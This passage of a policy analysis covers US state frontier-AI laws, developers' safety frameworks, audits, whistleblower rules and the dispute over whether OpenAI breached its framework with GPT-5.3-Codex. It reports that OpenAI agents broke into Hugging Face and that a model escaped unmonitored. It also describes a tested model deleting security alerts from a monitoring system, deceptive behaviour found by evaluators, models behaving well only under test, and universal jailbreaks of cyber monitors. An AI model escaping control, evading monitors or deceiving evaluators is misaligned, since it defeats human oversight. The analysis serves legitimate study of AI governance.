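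The revision of May 2026 is harder to classify. Version 3.0 set a threshold for models that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The threshold is now harder to reach in one respect, because the model must be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, but easier in another, because damage comparable to that of COVID-19 is enough. In its summary, Anthropic explains only that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". A justification that short might satisfy SB 53, but readers could not tell from it whether the commitment had become weaker.

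### OpenAI's changes after July 2026

OpenAI mostly made its practices stricter after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that its model Astra might reach the Critical cyber level. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, describes stronger isolation for the company's research systems and a new monitoring system. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

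These rules mainly concern what a model does during training and testing, so they do little to stop a customer from jailbreaking it. But by November, OpenAI had extended monitoring to most settings where customers use its frontier models, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). That could help catch a criminal who directs a model to attack someone. The company also held back the model GPT-6.1 Astra and introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use.

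The future of OpenAI's older promises is less clear. The company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August but appears not to have published a new version by the time of the November post. The new version could tighten, loosen or otherwise change the promise to halt development at the Critical level.

OpenAI's stated reason was that its ability to understand and secure its models had to stay ahead of their capabilities. Critics could point to its earlier failures, and Constantin stressed its admission that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) adds that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August and gave its duties to other groups, which raised concerns about weaker oversight. That account is weak evidence because it is an AI-generated summary of news coverage.

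According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI argued in its defence that it had accepted a competitive disadvantage by pausing training without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It wants shared standards so that more careful companies do not fall behind. Anthropic used much the same argument to justify loosening its policy, but OpenAI's pause shows that competition does not always lead a company to relax its rules.

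A stricter practice that a company describes only in a blog post is much easier to abandon than one in its legal framework. OpenAI could drop the 30-minute rule without amending the framework or publishing a justification under SB 53, although it could not mislead the public about having done so. If it moved the rule into its Frontier Governance Framework, every missed alert could become a violation. The law therefore gives OpenAI a reason to keep its best new commitments out of the framework.

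### Clauses that respond to rivals

Some policies let a developer relax its safeguards, without amending the policy, if a competitor releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause requires OpenAI's safeguards to remain more protective than the competitor's. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, and the revision divided AI safety experts.

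Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar clause in a footnote. If another developer reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own, because doing so would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

Version 3.0 reverses the arrangement. Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model if it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors have strong protections that it cannot match. "Highly capable" means a model that could double the pace of AI progress, so neither promise applies to an ordinary model with a weak filter against weapons requests. If Anthropic relies heavily on the risks its rivals pose to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve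 the Risk Report.

The argument that a developer adds little risk is stronger in some cases than others. Suppose an attacker has a 50 percent chance of jailbreaking a rival's model and a 5 percent chance of jailbreaking OpenAI's. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one attack works is

1 − (0.50 × 0.95) = 52.5 percent.

If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards until an attacker has a 20 percent chance of getting past them, the attacker's chance of getting past at least one of the two developers' safeguards rises by 7.5 percentage points, to 60 percent, even though OpenAI's safeguards are still much stronger than the rival's. If the rival then repairs its model and reduces its own figure to 5 percent, the attacker's overall chance is 24 percent, compared with about 10 percent if OpenAI had never relaxed. A clause of this kind therefore needs a rule for restoring safeguards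 as well as for lowering them.

If a developer put such a clause in the framework it must follow under SB 53, using the clause would probably not count as a modification, since the text would stay the same. The developer would then not have to publish a justification unless the clause required one.

### Does the law reward vague promises?

The state can enforce a precise promise more easily than a vague one, so a cautious lawyer would advise a company to promise "appropriate" outside testing instead of 200 hours of it.

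The fine is probably too small to explain much of this incentive. Suppose a company has $20 billion in annual revenue and expects a new model to raise that by 5 percent. A six-week delay would cost it about $115 million, while California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million. Amending the framework before the release would cost almost nothing. Having to keep a precise promise, and the embarrassment of a public finding that it did not, are larger burdens on the company than the fine.

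Companies loosened precise promises even before the law made them enforceable. After missing its evaluation deadline by three days in 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It concluded that it needed "more flexibility" in its policies and better tracking of its compliance with them. It argued, reasonably, that the shorter interval led to rushed testing. But the episode shows how a company can respond to a minor breach by relaxing the commitment it broke.

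Reputation puts some pressure on developers not to weaken their commitments. After version 3.0 appeared, readers told Anthropic that parts of it were unclear, and the company clarified them within six weeks but did not restore the pledge to pause. A company that never promised to pause cannot be criticized for abandoning that promise, so reputational pressure falls mostly on companies that made ambitious promises, and other developers may conclude that it is safer to promise less.

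Customer demand seems a weak substitute for a legal minimum. Most customers want a model that works and protects their data, and the victims of a biological attack would mostly be people who had never bought anything from the developer. Some customers could demand stronger safeguards and write specific tests into their contracts, particularly banks and public bodies that do not want a supplier involved in a scandal.

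The required headings prevent a developer from omitting a topic, but they do little to ensure that its commitments on that topic are strong, even in New York, where the law also requires detail.

A public record of each weakened commitment is probably the most useful check on developers. Reporters can ask about a deleted promise, and legislators can cite a series of deletions as evidence that voluntary limits do not last. Anthropic's log of its policy lists old versions with reasons for the changes. It includes marked-up comparisons for several minor revisions but not for version 3.0, and SB 53 does not require such comparisons. Outsiders can keep their own records, with mixed results. In August 2026, the website tracker ConductAtlas (2026) reported an update to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework when only the articles featured on the page had changed.

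Even with a complete record, readers can tell that a company has weakened a commitment only if the original wording was precise. A company that promised "appropriate" testing can do less testing without changing the text.

Lawmakers could reduce the danger of last-minute changes by requiring a developer to publish a weaker commitment 30 days before relying on it, while letting stricter ones take effect immediately. Changes that weaken some commitments and strengthen others, like Anthropic's revision in May, would also require 30 days' notice. A developer whose testers found a universal jailbreak a week before launch would then have to delay the launch whether or not it amended its framework, and could use the time to repair the safeguard.

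## Who checks whether a developer follows its framework?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to follow their published frameworks, but neither law sets up regular inspections. The states have to rely on public documents, outside tests, employees who report problems and, if an attorney general opens an investigation, subpoenas. Illinois will add annual audits in 2028.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that "we test our safeguards against expert attackers before release". For each of its last three models, the developer hired five outside specialists to attack the safeguards for two weeks. For the next model, managers move the launch earlier, and two of the developer's own engineers spend an afternoon on the attacks instead. The developer still writes in the system card that experts tested the safeguards before release.

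To judge whether a developer broke a commitment in its framework, an investigator would need to know who tested the safeguards, how long they spent and which version they attacked. The developer holds almost all of that information.

### Readers and outside researchers

Anyone can compare the framework with the report on the new model, which must summarise the steps the developer took to follow the framework and how far outside evaluators were involved. If the company described its test honestly, readers would see that it lasted only an afternoon. If it invented a two-week test, it would probably violate the ban on misleading statements. The vague sentence in the system card avoids both problems, because the two engineers are arguably experts and did test the safeguards.

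Public documents can still be enough for an accusation. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has filed a complaint that OpenAI broke its framework.

Outside researchers can go further by attacking the released product. If one of them finds a universal jailbreak within an hour of the launch, she has not proved that the company cut its test short, because a proper test can also miss things. Bayes' rule shows how much her discovery should change an investigator's mind. If *S* means that the company skimped on the test and *J* means that someone quickly found a jailbreak, then

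P(*S* | *J*) = P(*J* | *S*) P(*S*) / [P(*J* | *S*) P(*S*) + P(*J* | not *S*) P(not *S*)].

Suppose an investigator starts with a 5 percent suspicion that a company skimped on testing. She thinks a quick jailbreak would turn up 60 percent of the time after a poor test and 10 percent of the time after a good one. If one does turn up, her suspicion should rise to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.095), or 24 percent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a jailbreak can justify an investigation without settling it.

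Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to give researchers access, and a developer can ban accounts that send suspicious requests.

### Employees

A developer's engineers and their managers know whether it followed its framework. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added a chapter to the state's Labor Code that protects some of them if they report that it did not.

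The chapter applies to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop a covered employee from informing the attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague with the power to fix the problem, or retaliate against her for doing so. The protection applies only if she has reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

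If a company fires an employee who made a report and she sues, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have fired her anyway. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her lawyers' fees.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous employee reports. They must update the employee every month on the investigation and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter, except for any officer or director the employee has accused.

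One of the two engineers would probably count as a covered employee under SB 53. A salesperson who read about the test in an email probably would not, although California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report legal violations to the government. The five outside specialists who lost the work were never employees of the developer. SB 53 also does not protect someone who takes the story to a newspaper.

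Vague promises weaken these protections too. If a framework promises two weeks of outside testing and the model gets an afternoon, an engineer who knows this has good reason to believe that the developer violated its framework. If the framework promises only "appropriate" testing, she can be much less confident. She would then have to argue on the other ground, that the model poses a specific and substantial danger, which is difficult when nobody has tested it properly.

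There is no official count yet of employees who have used the protections. Their reports are exempt from California's public records law. The attorney general's first annual summary is due in January 2027 and will contain only anonymised and combined figures.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York depend on the state's general labour law. Illinois copied most of California's protections and added its emergency management agency to the list of officials an employee can approach. But the public-records exemption for employees' reports refers to section 30 of the Illinois act, apparently by mistake, since the whistleblower protections are in section 20. Until lawmakers correct this, employees cannot be certain that their reports will stay confidential.

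### What state officials can demand

| Office | What it receives automatically | What else it can obtain | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | SB 53 gives it no power to demand test records | Both kinds of document |
| California attorney general | Nothing about routine tests, though employees can report to the office | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | Employees' reports |
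| New York's DIGIT | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use; registration statements | Whatever it can lawfully add through rules or the registration form | Incident reports and summaries |
| Illinois emergency management agency and attorney general | Incident reports; the redacted audit report, once audits begin in 2028 | The audit report on request, still with redactions | Incident reports; unredacted audit reports and auditors' notes in the state's possession |

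California's Office of Emergency Services would not normally learn about the shortened afternoon test. The summaries it receives cover risks from the company's own use of its models, but the test concerned safeguards for customers. Shortening a test is also not a critical safety incident. The office could find out only if someone told it or after something had gone badly wrong.

The attorney general has much stronger powers. General California law allows the attorney general to demand documents and testimony during an investigation, before filing a lawsuit. The state has subpoenaed OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. A subpoena about the shortened test could cover the specialists' contracts and invoices, the engineers' logs, and the messages in which managers moved the launch date. With those records, the attorney general could probably determine within weeks whether the developer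 followed its framework, which outsiders might be unable to establish without them.

But the attorney general needs a reason to investigate, and the records must still exist when the investigation begins. SB 53 requires a developer to keep for five years the unredacted versions of documents it publishes, but not the logs of a test it never published. A company that routinely deleted such logs after 90 days, before any investigation began, would probably not violate SB 53 unless it had promised in its framework to keep them.

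Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer's registration statement to New York's DIGIT office must contain "all the information required by the office". DIGIT could try to use this little-noticed provision to ask every company for a list of the red-team tests it ran that year. A company that answered falsely would risk the same daily fine as one that failed to register. Developers could object that the act then lists what a statement identifies, which is names, addresses, owners and contacts, not safety tests. DIGIT would have a stronger legal basis if it used its rulemaking power to require the same information.

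DIGIT cannot seek the main penalties itself. It must consider passing incident reports and summaries of internal risks to the New York attorney general, who can then sue. Documents that DIGIT sends to another government body remain exempt from the state's public records law.

### Illinois's annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act copies most of SB 53, but it is the first US law to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

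Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the change as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. This is fair if "processes" excludes the safeguards themselves, because the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not require the auditor to attempt any jailbreaks. The auditor examines compliance with section 10, which contains the duties to publish and follow a framework, report on new models and avoid misleading statements.

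An audit is good at finding the kind of breach in the example. The auditor would ask for the specialists' contracts and the test logs, and find that two employees had done the work in an afternoon. The report would have to describe the deviation if it was material, explain the company's reasons and recommend improvements.

Now suppose the company had kept its promise and had five specialists attack the safeguards for two weeks. They found a universal jailbreak, and the company released the model anyway. If the company had promised in its framework only to run the test, the auditor could correctly report that it had complied, even though the safeguards did not work.

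How much an auditor has to check depends on what the framework promises. If the framework promised a result, the auditor would have to look at results. For example, xAI's framework once said its model would answer no more than 1 in 20 restricted questions. Auditing that promise would require checking the score and perhaps repeating the test.

#### Who pays, and what the auditor can see

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Payment may not depend on the findings, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the act does not limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor, or prevent it from switching to a more lenient firm after a critical report. An auditor that wants to be hired again has some reason to treat a doubtful case as substantial compliance.

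Auditors are entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" to do the audit, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require them to read those materials on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. These restrictions protect dangerous information, such as a working jailbreak, but they would make it hard for an auditor to compare hundreds of pages of logs with a company's claims. It is unclear whether "materials" includes access to the model and its classifiers, which an auditor would need for any independent test.

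In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins, another law firm, expects a shortage of qualified auditors. Financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. The firm suggests that companies with experience in cybersecurity audits could learn the rest by 2028.

#### What the public will learn

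Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report must cover the developer's internal controls, the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Even a heavily redacted copy would give outsiders more information than they get in California, where no independent party has to confirm that a developer followed its framework.

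The state receives the same redacted copy. This is weaker than California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have let the attorney general obtain the unredacted report on request, according to the California Legislature. The Illinois attorney general may be able to obtain the full report through a separate investigation. Lawmakers apparently expected this to happen sometimes, because they exempted unredacted reports the state holds from public records requests.

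According to the Daily Herald, lawmakers amended the bill in response to concerns from the AI developer Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and Secure AI, an advocacy group. The amendments clarified the auditors' qualifications and the contents of the audit, and added protections for proprietary information. Lawmakers also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028.

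A company that does not get the audit done faces the same maximum penalties as in New York. A critical audit does not itself bring a fine, but the attorney general can pursue the violations it documents.

Illinois's audits could also influence federal law. A House bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would require independent audits of large frontier developers nationwide, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The Illinois act lets a developer comply by following a federal regime instead, only if that regime includes audits substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter.

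### Other outside checks

California passed two more laws on outside checks, AB 1405 and SB 813, in September 2026. AB 1405 began as a bill to make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct by auditors. SB 813 began as a plan for the state to approve private organisations that would certify AI models. Neither bill originally required frontier developers to have a yearly audit.

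Some developers have also promised to undergo closer scrutiny than any of these laws requires. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside a developer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

An embedded evaluator could be much better placed than an annual auditor to notice a shortened test. The evaluator could see that the specialists had not arrived, ask why, and object before the launch. An auditor might discover the same thing ten months later, after millions of people had used the model. How much the public gains depends on whether evaluators can see tests of misuse safeguards and publish without the company's approval, and on who can dismiss them.

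The pledges are voluntary, so a company that dismissed the evaluators would violate SB 53 by doing so only if it had included the pledge in its framework.

### Can outside tests verify safety claims?

Seth and Sankarapu argue that most of these checks, however well they are done, cannot verify the most important safety claims. Suppose one model has a hidden objective but behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and another has no such objective. Both give the same answers, so an evaluator who sees only answers cannot tell them apart, even with more tests of the same kind.

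One paper examines 21 laws, policies and voluntary frameworks from around the world. For most of them, it compares the model access that the required evidence seems to call for with the access that outside evaluators usually get, and it calls the difference the "audit gap". An instrument is rated green if evaluators already have enough access, amber if special arrangements could close the gap, and red, as SB 53 is, if the necessary access is not available at scale.

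One proposal is to check developers' claims using evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. In one experiment cited in support of the proposal, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. In a proposed voluntary pilot, a developer would make a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making a biological weapon, and supply a probe and two other kinds of internal evidence. An outside evaluator would try to reproduce the results on secure hardware and publish the outcome, even if the attempt failed.

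The argument is strong for hidden objectives but much weaker for misuse safeguards, as Seth and Sankarapu largely accept. If a researcher gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, she has shown that the safeguard failed and does not need to look inside the model. Another researcher can repeat the attack.

A claim that no universal jailbreak exists is harder to check, because nobody can try every attack. A probe of the model's internal activity would not remove this difficulty, which comes from the number of possible attacks rather than from a model concealing its intentions. Many safeguards also sit outside the model, so a probe would not show whether the output classifier was switched on or whether staff had banned a suspicious user.

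Seth and Sankarapu's concern about comparable conditions applies to outside tests, because a developer could apply stricter filters to accounts it knows belong to researchers. Evaluators can reduce this risk by testing through ordinary accounts, if the developer's terms allow it.

An investigator needs contracts, logs and witnesses to check whether a developer kept its promise to test against expert attackers before release. The model's answers and internal activity can't show who attacked its safeguards, so an ordinary auditor would be more useful for this promise than an interpretability researcher.

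Seth and Sankarapu's red rating for SB 53 also depends on a demanding reading of the law, in which developers must establish that a model has no hidden objectives and limited potential to escape control. SB 53 instead requires developers to describe how they approach catastrophic risk, follow that description and summarise their assessments. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that lawmakers may have deliberately chosen to regulate process instead of outcomes. They wrongly claim that SB 53 dropped civil penalties, but they are right that it dropped SB 1047's outside audits.

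### Is a breach worth the risk?

California can fine a developer at most $1 million for one violation. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.005 percent of revenue, or about 26 minutes of sales. If California, New York and Illinois each imposed the maximum for a first violation, the total would be $3 million, or about 79 minutes of sales.

Now compare the fine with what the company saves by cutting a two-week test to an afternoon. If the new model will bring in $1 billion a year, two weeks of sales are worth about $38 million. Some of those sales would only have come later, and running the model costs money, so suppose the real gain is $10 million. A company that cared only about money would keep its promise if

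*p* × (*F* + *R*) > *G*,

where *p* is the chance that someone exposes the breach, *F* is the fine, *R* is every other cost of exposure, and *G* is the gain from the breach.

If a $1 million fine were the only cost of exposure, the company would break its promise even if it were certain to be caught. If the chance of exposure is 20 percent, the other costs must exceed $49 million to deter the company. An annual audit that raised the chance to 80 percent would lower that threshold to $11.5 million. With these invented but plausible numbers, making exposure more likely would deter the company far more than tripling the fine, as long as exposure has large costs besides the fine.

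A court order could hurt a developer more than a fine. California's attorney general might seek one under the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. If a developer skipped a test it had promised in order to save time, and a judge ordered it to complete the test before selling its next model, it would lose the time it had tried to save.

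Private lawsuits could also provide a check. New York and Illinois do not let individuals sue under their frontier AI acts, but both acts leave other legal duties and remedies in place. If an attacker used a developer's model to hurt people, the victims could sue for negligence, demand the test records and show a jury that the developer had skipped its own safety check. They would still have to prove that a proper test would have prevented the harm. Damages after a mass-casualty attack could reach billions of dollars, but the developer may consider such an attack too unlikely to affect its plans for a single launch.

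If a developer doesn't follow its framework, business customers whose contracts require it to could cancel. The developer also depends on a few safety specialists, some of whom would resign rather than sign off on a test that never took place.

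## What happened when OpenAI was accused of breaking its framework?

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Within days, the Midas Project accused the company of omitting safeguards that its own Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. The dispute was the first public test of the duty to follow a published framework, and it depended on how to read one row of a table.

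### Why OpenAI treated the model as High

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, the lower of its framework's two danger levels, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but it was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking evaluations. One tests whether a model can plan and carry out whole attacks on simulated networks, and a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios, while its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, passed 8.

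OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the High level, so it applied the matching safeguards as a precaution. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less cautious, writing on X that this was the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, as Fortune (2026) reported.

OpenAI's safeguards against misuse included training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and using automated monitors to send risky traffic to a less capable model, according to its *Cyber Safety* page for software developers. The Midas Project's complaint concerned a different danger, misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. A misaligned model with strong hacking skills might disable the systems that monitor it or sabotage research, without any user asking it to.

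### The disputed clause

A table in the Preparedness Framework lists the risk that each capability level creates and the safeguards OpenAI requires at that level. Four passages in the framework are relevant to the dispute.

| Passage | What it contains | Whose reading it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cyber capability | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment | Midas Project |
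| Risk from High cyber capability | Models could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" | OpenAI |
| Entry on long-range autonomy | If a model is High in any tracked category, require a misalignment safeguards report | Disputed, but probably OpenAI |
| Appendix on misalignment safeguards | A developer can meet the standard by showing that the model cannot act autonomously | Partly both |

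In a note in the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. It promised to clarify the wording in future versions.

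OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the clause. The safeguards exist because an autonomous model might break out of its restrictions, so they would be much less necessary if the model could not act for long on its own.

The Midas Project's reading fits the framework's wording better. OpenAI wrote conditions into the list of safeguards, requiring misuse safeguards for external deployment and misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, but it did not add "if the model also has long-range autonomy". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post from before the dispute, also said that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards.

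The entry on long-range autonomy probably applies only to models that have that ability, because OpenAI lists the misalignment report as a response to it. The entry also mentions High capability in any category, which would settle the matter against OpenAI if High capability alone were enough. But then every model with High biological capability would need a misalignment report, and the table's biology row does not ask for one.

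The appendix narrows the difference between the two readings. Under either one, OpenAI could use a model widely without the safeguards if the model lacked long-range autonomy. The readings differ when nobody is sure whether a model has that autonomy, because OpenAI's reading requires the safeguards only once the model has it, while the Midas Project's requires them unless OpenAI can show that the model lacks it.

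### Did the model have long-range autonomy?

OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. It treated the model as lacking this autonomy, although it treated the model as having dangerous hacking ability because it could not rule that ability out.

An OpenAI spokesperson defended that judgement to Fortune, saying that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy in the substitute tests and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be certain, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

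The system card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance on the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario, the model set off security alerts, found a key in a log, used it to enter the monitoring system and deleted the alerts. This is the kind of skill that worried OpenAI when it wrote the clause, although it was not misalignment, because the model had instructions to attack the network. But the model completed none of the harder multi-stage attacks that the security company Irregular gave it. In Irregular's other tests, the model sometimes gave up or asked for hints, contrary to its instructions.

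The framework's definitions create a bigger problem for OpenAI. A model can reach the High level by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and a model that can do this alone has long-range autonomy almost by definition. OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company could reply that a model may also reach High just by finding and exploiting software flaws, or that long-range autonomy means something more sustained. Even so, it is hard to see how OpenAI could be unsure whether the model could automate these attacks but confident that it lacked long-range autonomy.

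If the safeguards were necessary, OpenAI might have argued that it had met the standard instead by showing that the model was well aligned. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low but nonzero rates of deceptive behaviour. OpenAI's monitoring of how its staff used the model also suggested that misbehaviour was unlikely. But OpenAI reviewed that activity only afterwards, and it wrote that such monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use. A prosecutor who accepted the Midas Project's reading would probably cite that admission first.

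### The accusation and the state's response

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. He told Nolan that the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed, so long as it does not violate the plan or lie about it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, wrote on X that OpenAI seemed to be blaming ambiguous criteria instead of admitting it had not followed its plan. The text did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

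The California attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not comment on any investigation, including whether one existed. Such confidentiality is normal and can protect evidence and a company that has done nothing wrong. It also meant the public could not tell whether the state had cleared OpenAI, was gathering evidence or had ignored the complaint.

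The argument continued after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Johnston said the model involved clearly had long-range autonomy and asked, "so where are the safeguards now". Nolan (2026) described the February dispute again in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* but reported no finding by the state.

### Who interprets a framework?

Before a court could interpret the Preparedness Framework, the state would have to show that SB 53 required OpenAI to follow that document in February. In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as its framework under SB 53. In the February statements that Nolan reported, OpenAI defended its reading of the Preparedness Framework and did not claim that the law covered a different document. By July, however, Nolan was describing the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment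 rather than a legal requirement.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, though the chief executive or a delegate can decide on a release without the group. These rules settle who interprets the framework and decides on releases within OpenAI, but they cannot bind a court.

SB 53 does not specify how a court should read an ambiguous framework. In contract law, courts often read an unclear term against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project. But a framework is not a contract, and courts are reluctant to punish someone under a rule that gave no fair warning. That principle may help OpenAI less than it would help most defendants, because OpenAI wrote the rule and could have made it clearer at any time.

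A court could instead ask how a reasonable reader would have understood the framework when OpenAI published it. This test suits a transparency law best, because customers and officials rely on the published words and cannot see what the company meant. The duty to follow a framework would have little force if courts always accepted the company's own interpretation, and companies would have even more reason to write vaguely if courts always chose the strictest possible reading.

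### Can a later explanation cure a breach?

OpenAI published its note with the model, before the Midas Project's accusation became public. But the disputed safeguards applied to large-scale use inside the company, which may have begun before the release. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had started monitoring internally deployed models "such as GPT-5.3-Codex" five months earlier. An investigator would therefore want to know both when staff began using this model widely and when OpenAI released it.

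The effect of the note depends on whether it clarified the framework or changed it. If the framework had always made autonomy a condition for the safeguards, OpenAI had not breached it, and the note simply explained why. If the framework had required the safeguards for every High cyber model, the note could at most change the rule from then on, and could not make up for the safeguards missing in the preceding weeks.

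Changing the framework would also have triggered SB 53's requirement to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI explained its view in the system card but put off changing the clause until a future version. The card might count as a justification, but it would be harder to call it a modified framework.

Internal records could help a court decide between the two explanations. If staff had written in April 2025 that the safeguards applied only to autonomous models, OpenAI's account of its intention would be credible. If someone first proposed that reading a week before the launch, when the safeguards were not ready, it would look like an excuse. The phrase "recently realized" fits either explanation.

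OpenAI could have avoided most of this by amending the clause before it used the model widely. The Midas Project argued that the company should have cleared up any confusion before the release. Amending the clause would have been easy, but it would not have made GPT-5.3-Codex safer.

### Is a good-faith reading a defence?

SB 53's good-faith defence would probably cover OpenAI's claim that it had complied, because its reading of the framework was at least arguable and it had told the public about the ambiguity. The defence applies to statements, so it would not cover a failure to follow the framework.

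If a court agreed with the Midas Project's reading of the clause, OpenAI could escape a penalty for saying that it had complied but still face one for omitting the safeguards. Its good faith might at most lower that penalty.

This division seems sensible. A developer should not be penalized for misreading a difficult sentence in an interview, but it should be held responsible when its own unclear drafting leads it to leave out a safeguard.

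### The jailbreaks that OpenAI accepted

The system card also contained unflattering results about misuse safeguards, but the complaint, as Nolan reported it, did not concern them. OpenAI had testers spend 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks of its cyber monitor, which blocks harmful requests and answers. They found six that worked on all six sample requests, and 14 that worked on at least four.

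The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found another universal jailbreak in about 10 hours. With up to 200 attempts at each request, it succeeded on about 78 percent of a set of prohibited cyber requests. If every request were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the chance of success on a single attempt, *p*, would satisfy

1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ = 0.778,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.75 percent. OpenAI could have described the same result as a success rate of 78 percent or of less than 1 percent.

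OpenAI decided not to delay the release over the jailbreaks its own testers found and said it would fix them. It argued that new ones would be hard to find, that monitoring could still catch people who used them, and that it could respond quickly to any that became public. The long search also tested only one layer of safeguards, on earlier models, so a real attacker would face other obstacles, including account bans. This argument is reasonable, but the claim that new jailbreaks would be hard to find is less convincing because the institute found one in 10 hours.

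An outsider would struggle to use these results to accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework. OpenAI promised misuse safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the framework lets it rely on resistance to jailbreaks, monitoring of users, restricted access or some combination. A universal jailbreak weakens the claim that a model resists jailbreaks, but OpenAI can still rely on monitoring and restricted access. The misalignment clause, by contrast, appeared to require safeguards whenever two conditions held, so a reader could check those conditions and ask where the safeguards were.

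Even precise promises about misuse can cause the same problems as the misalignment clause. Suppose a developer promises that outside specialists will test its biological safeguards by attacking them "before public release". It then sells a model to 5,000 businesses without the test and says that "public" meant individual customers. A court would again have to choose between the company's explanation and the ordinary meaning of its words. The developer could prevent the dispute by defining "public release", listing every exception next to the promise, and stating what it will do if a test is inconclusive.

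### What outsiders learned from two public documents

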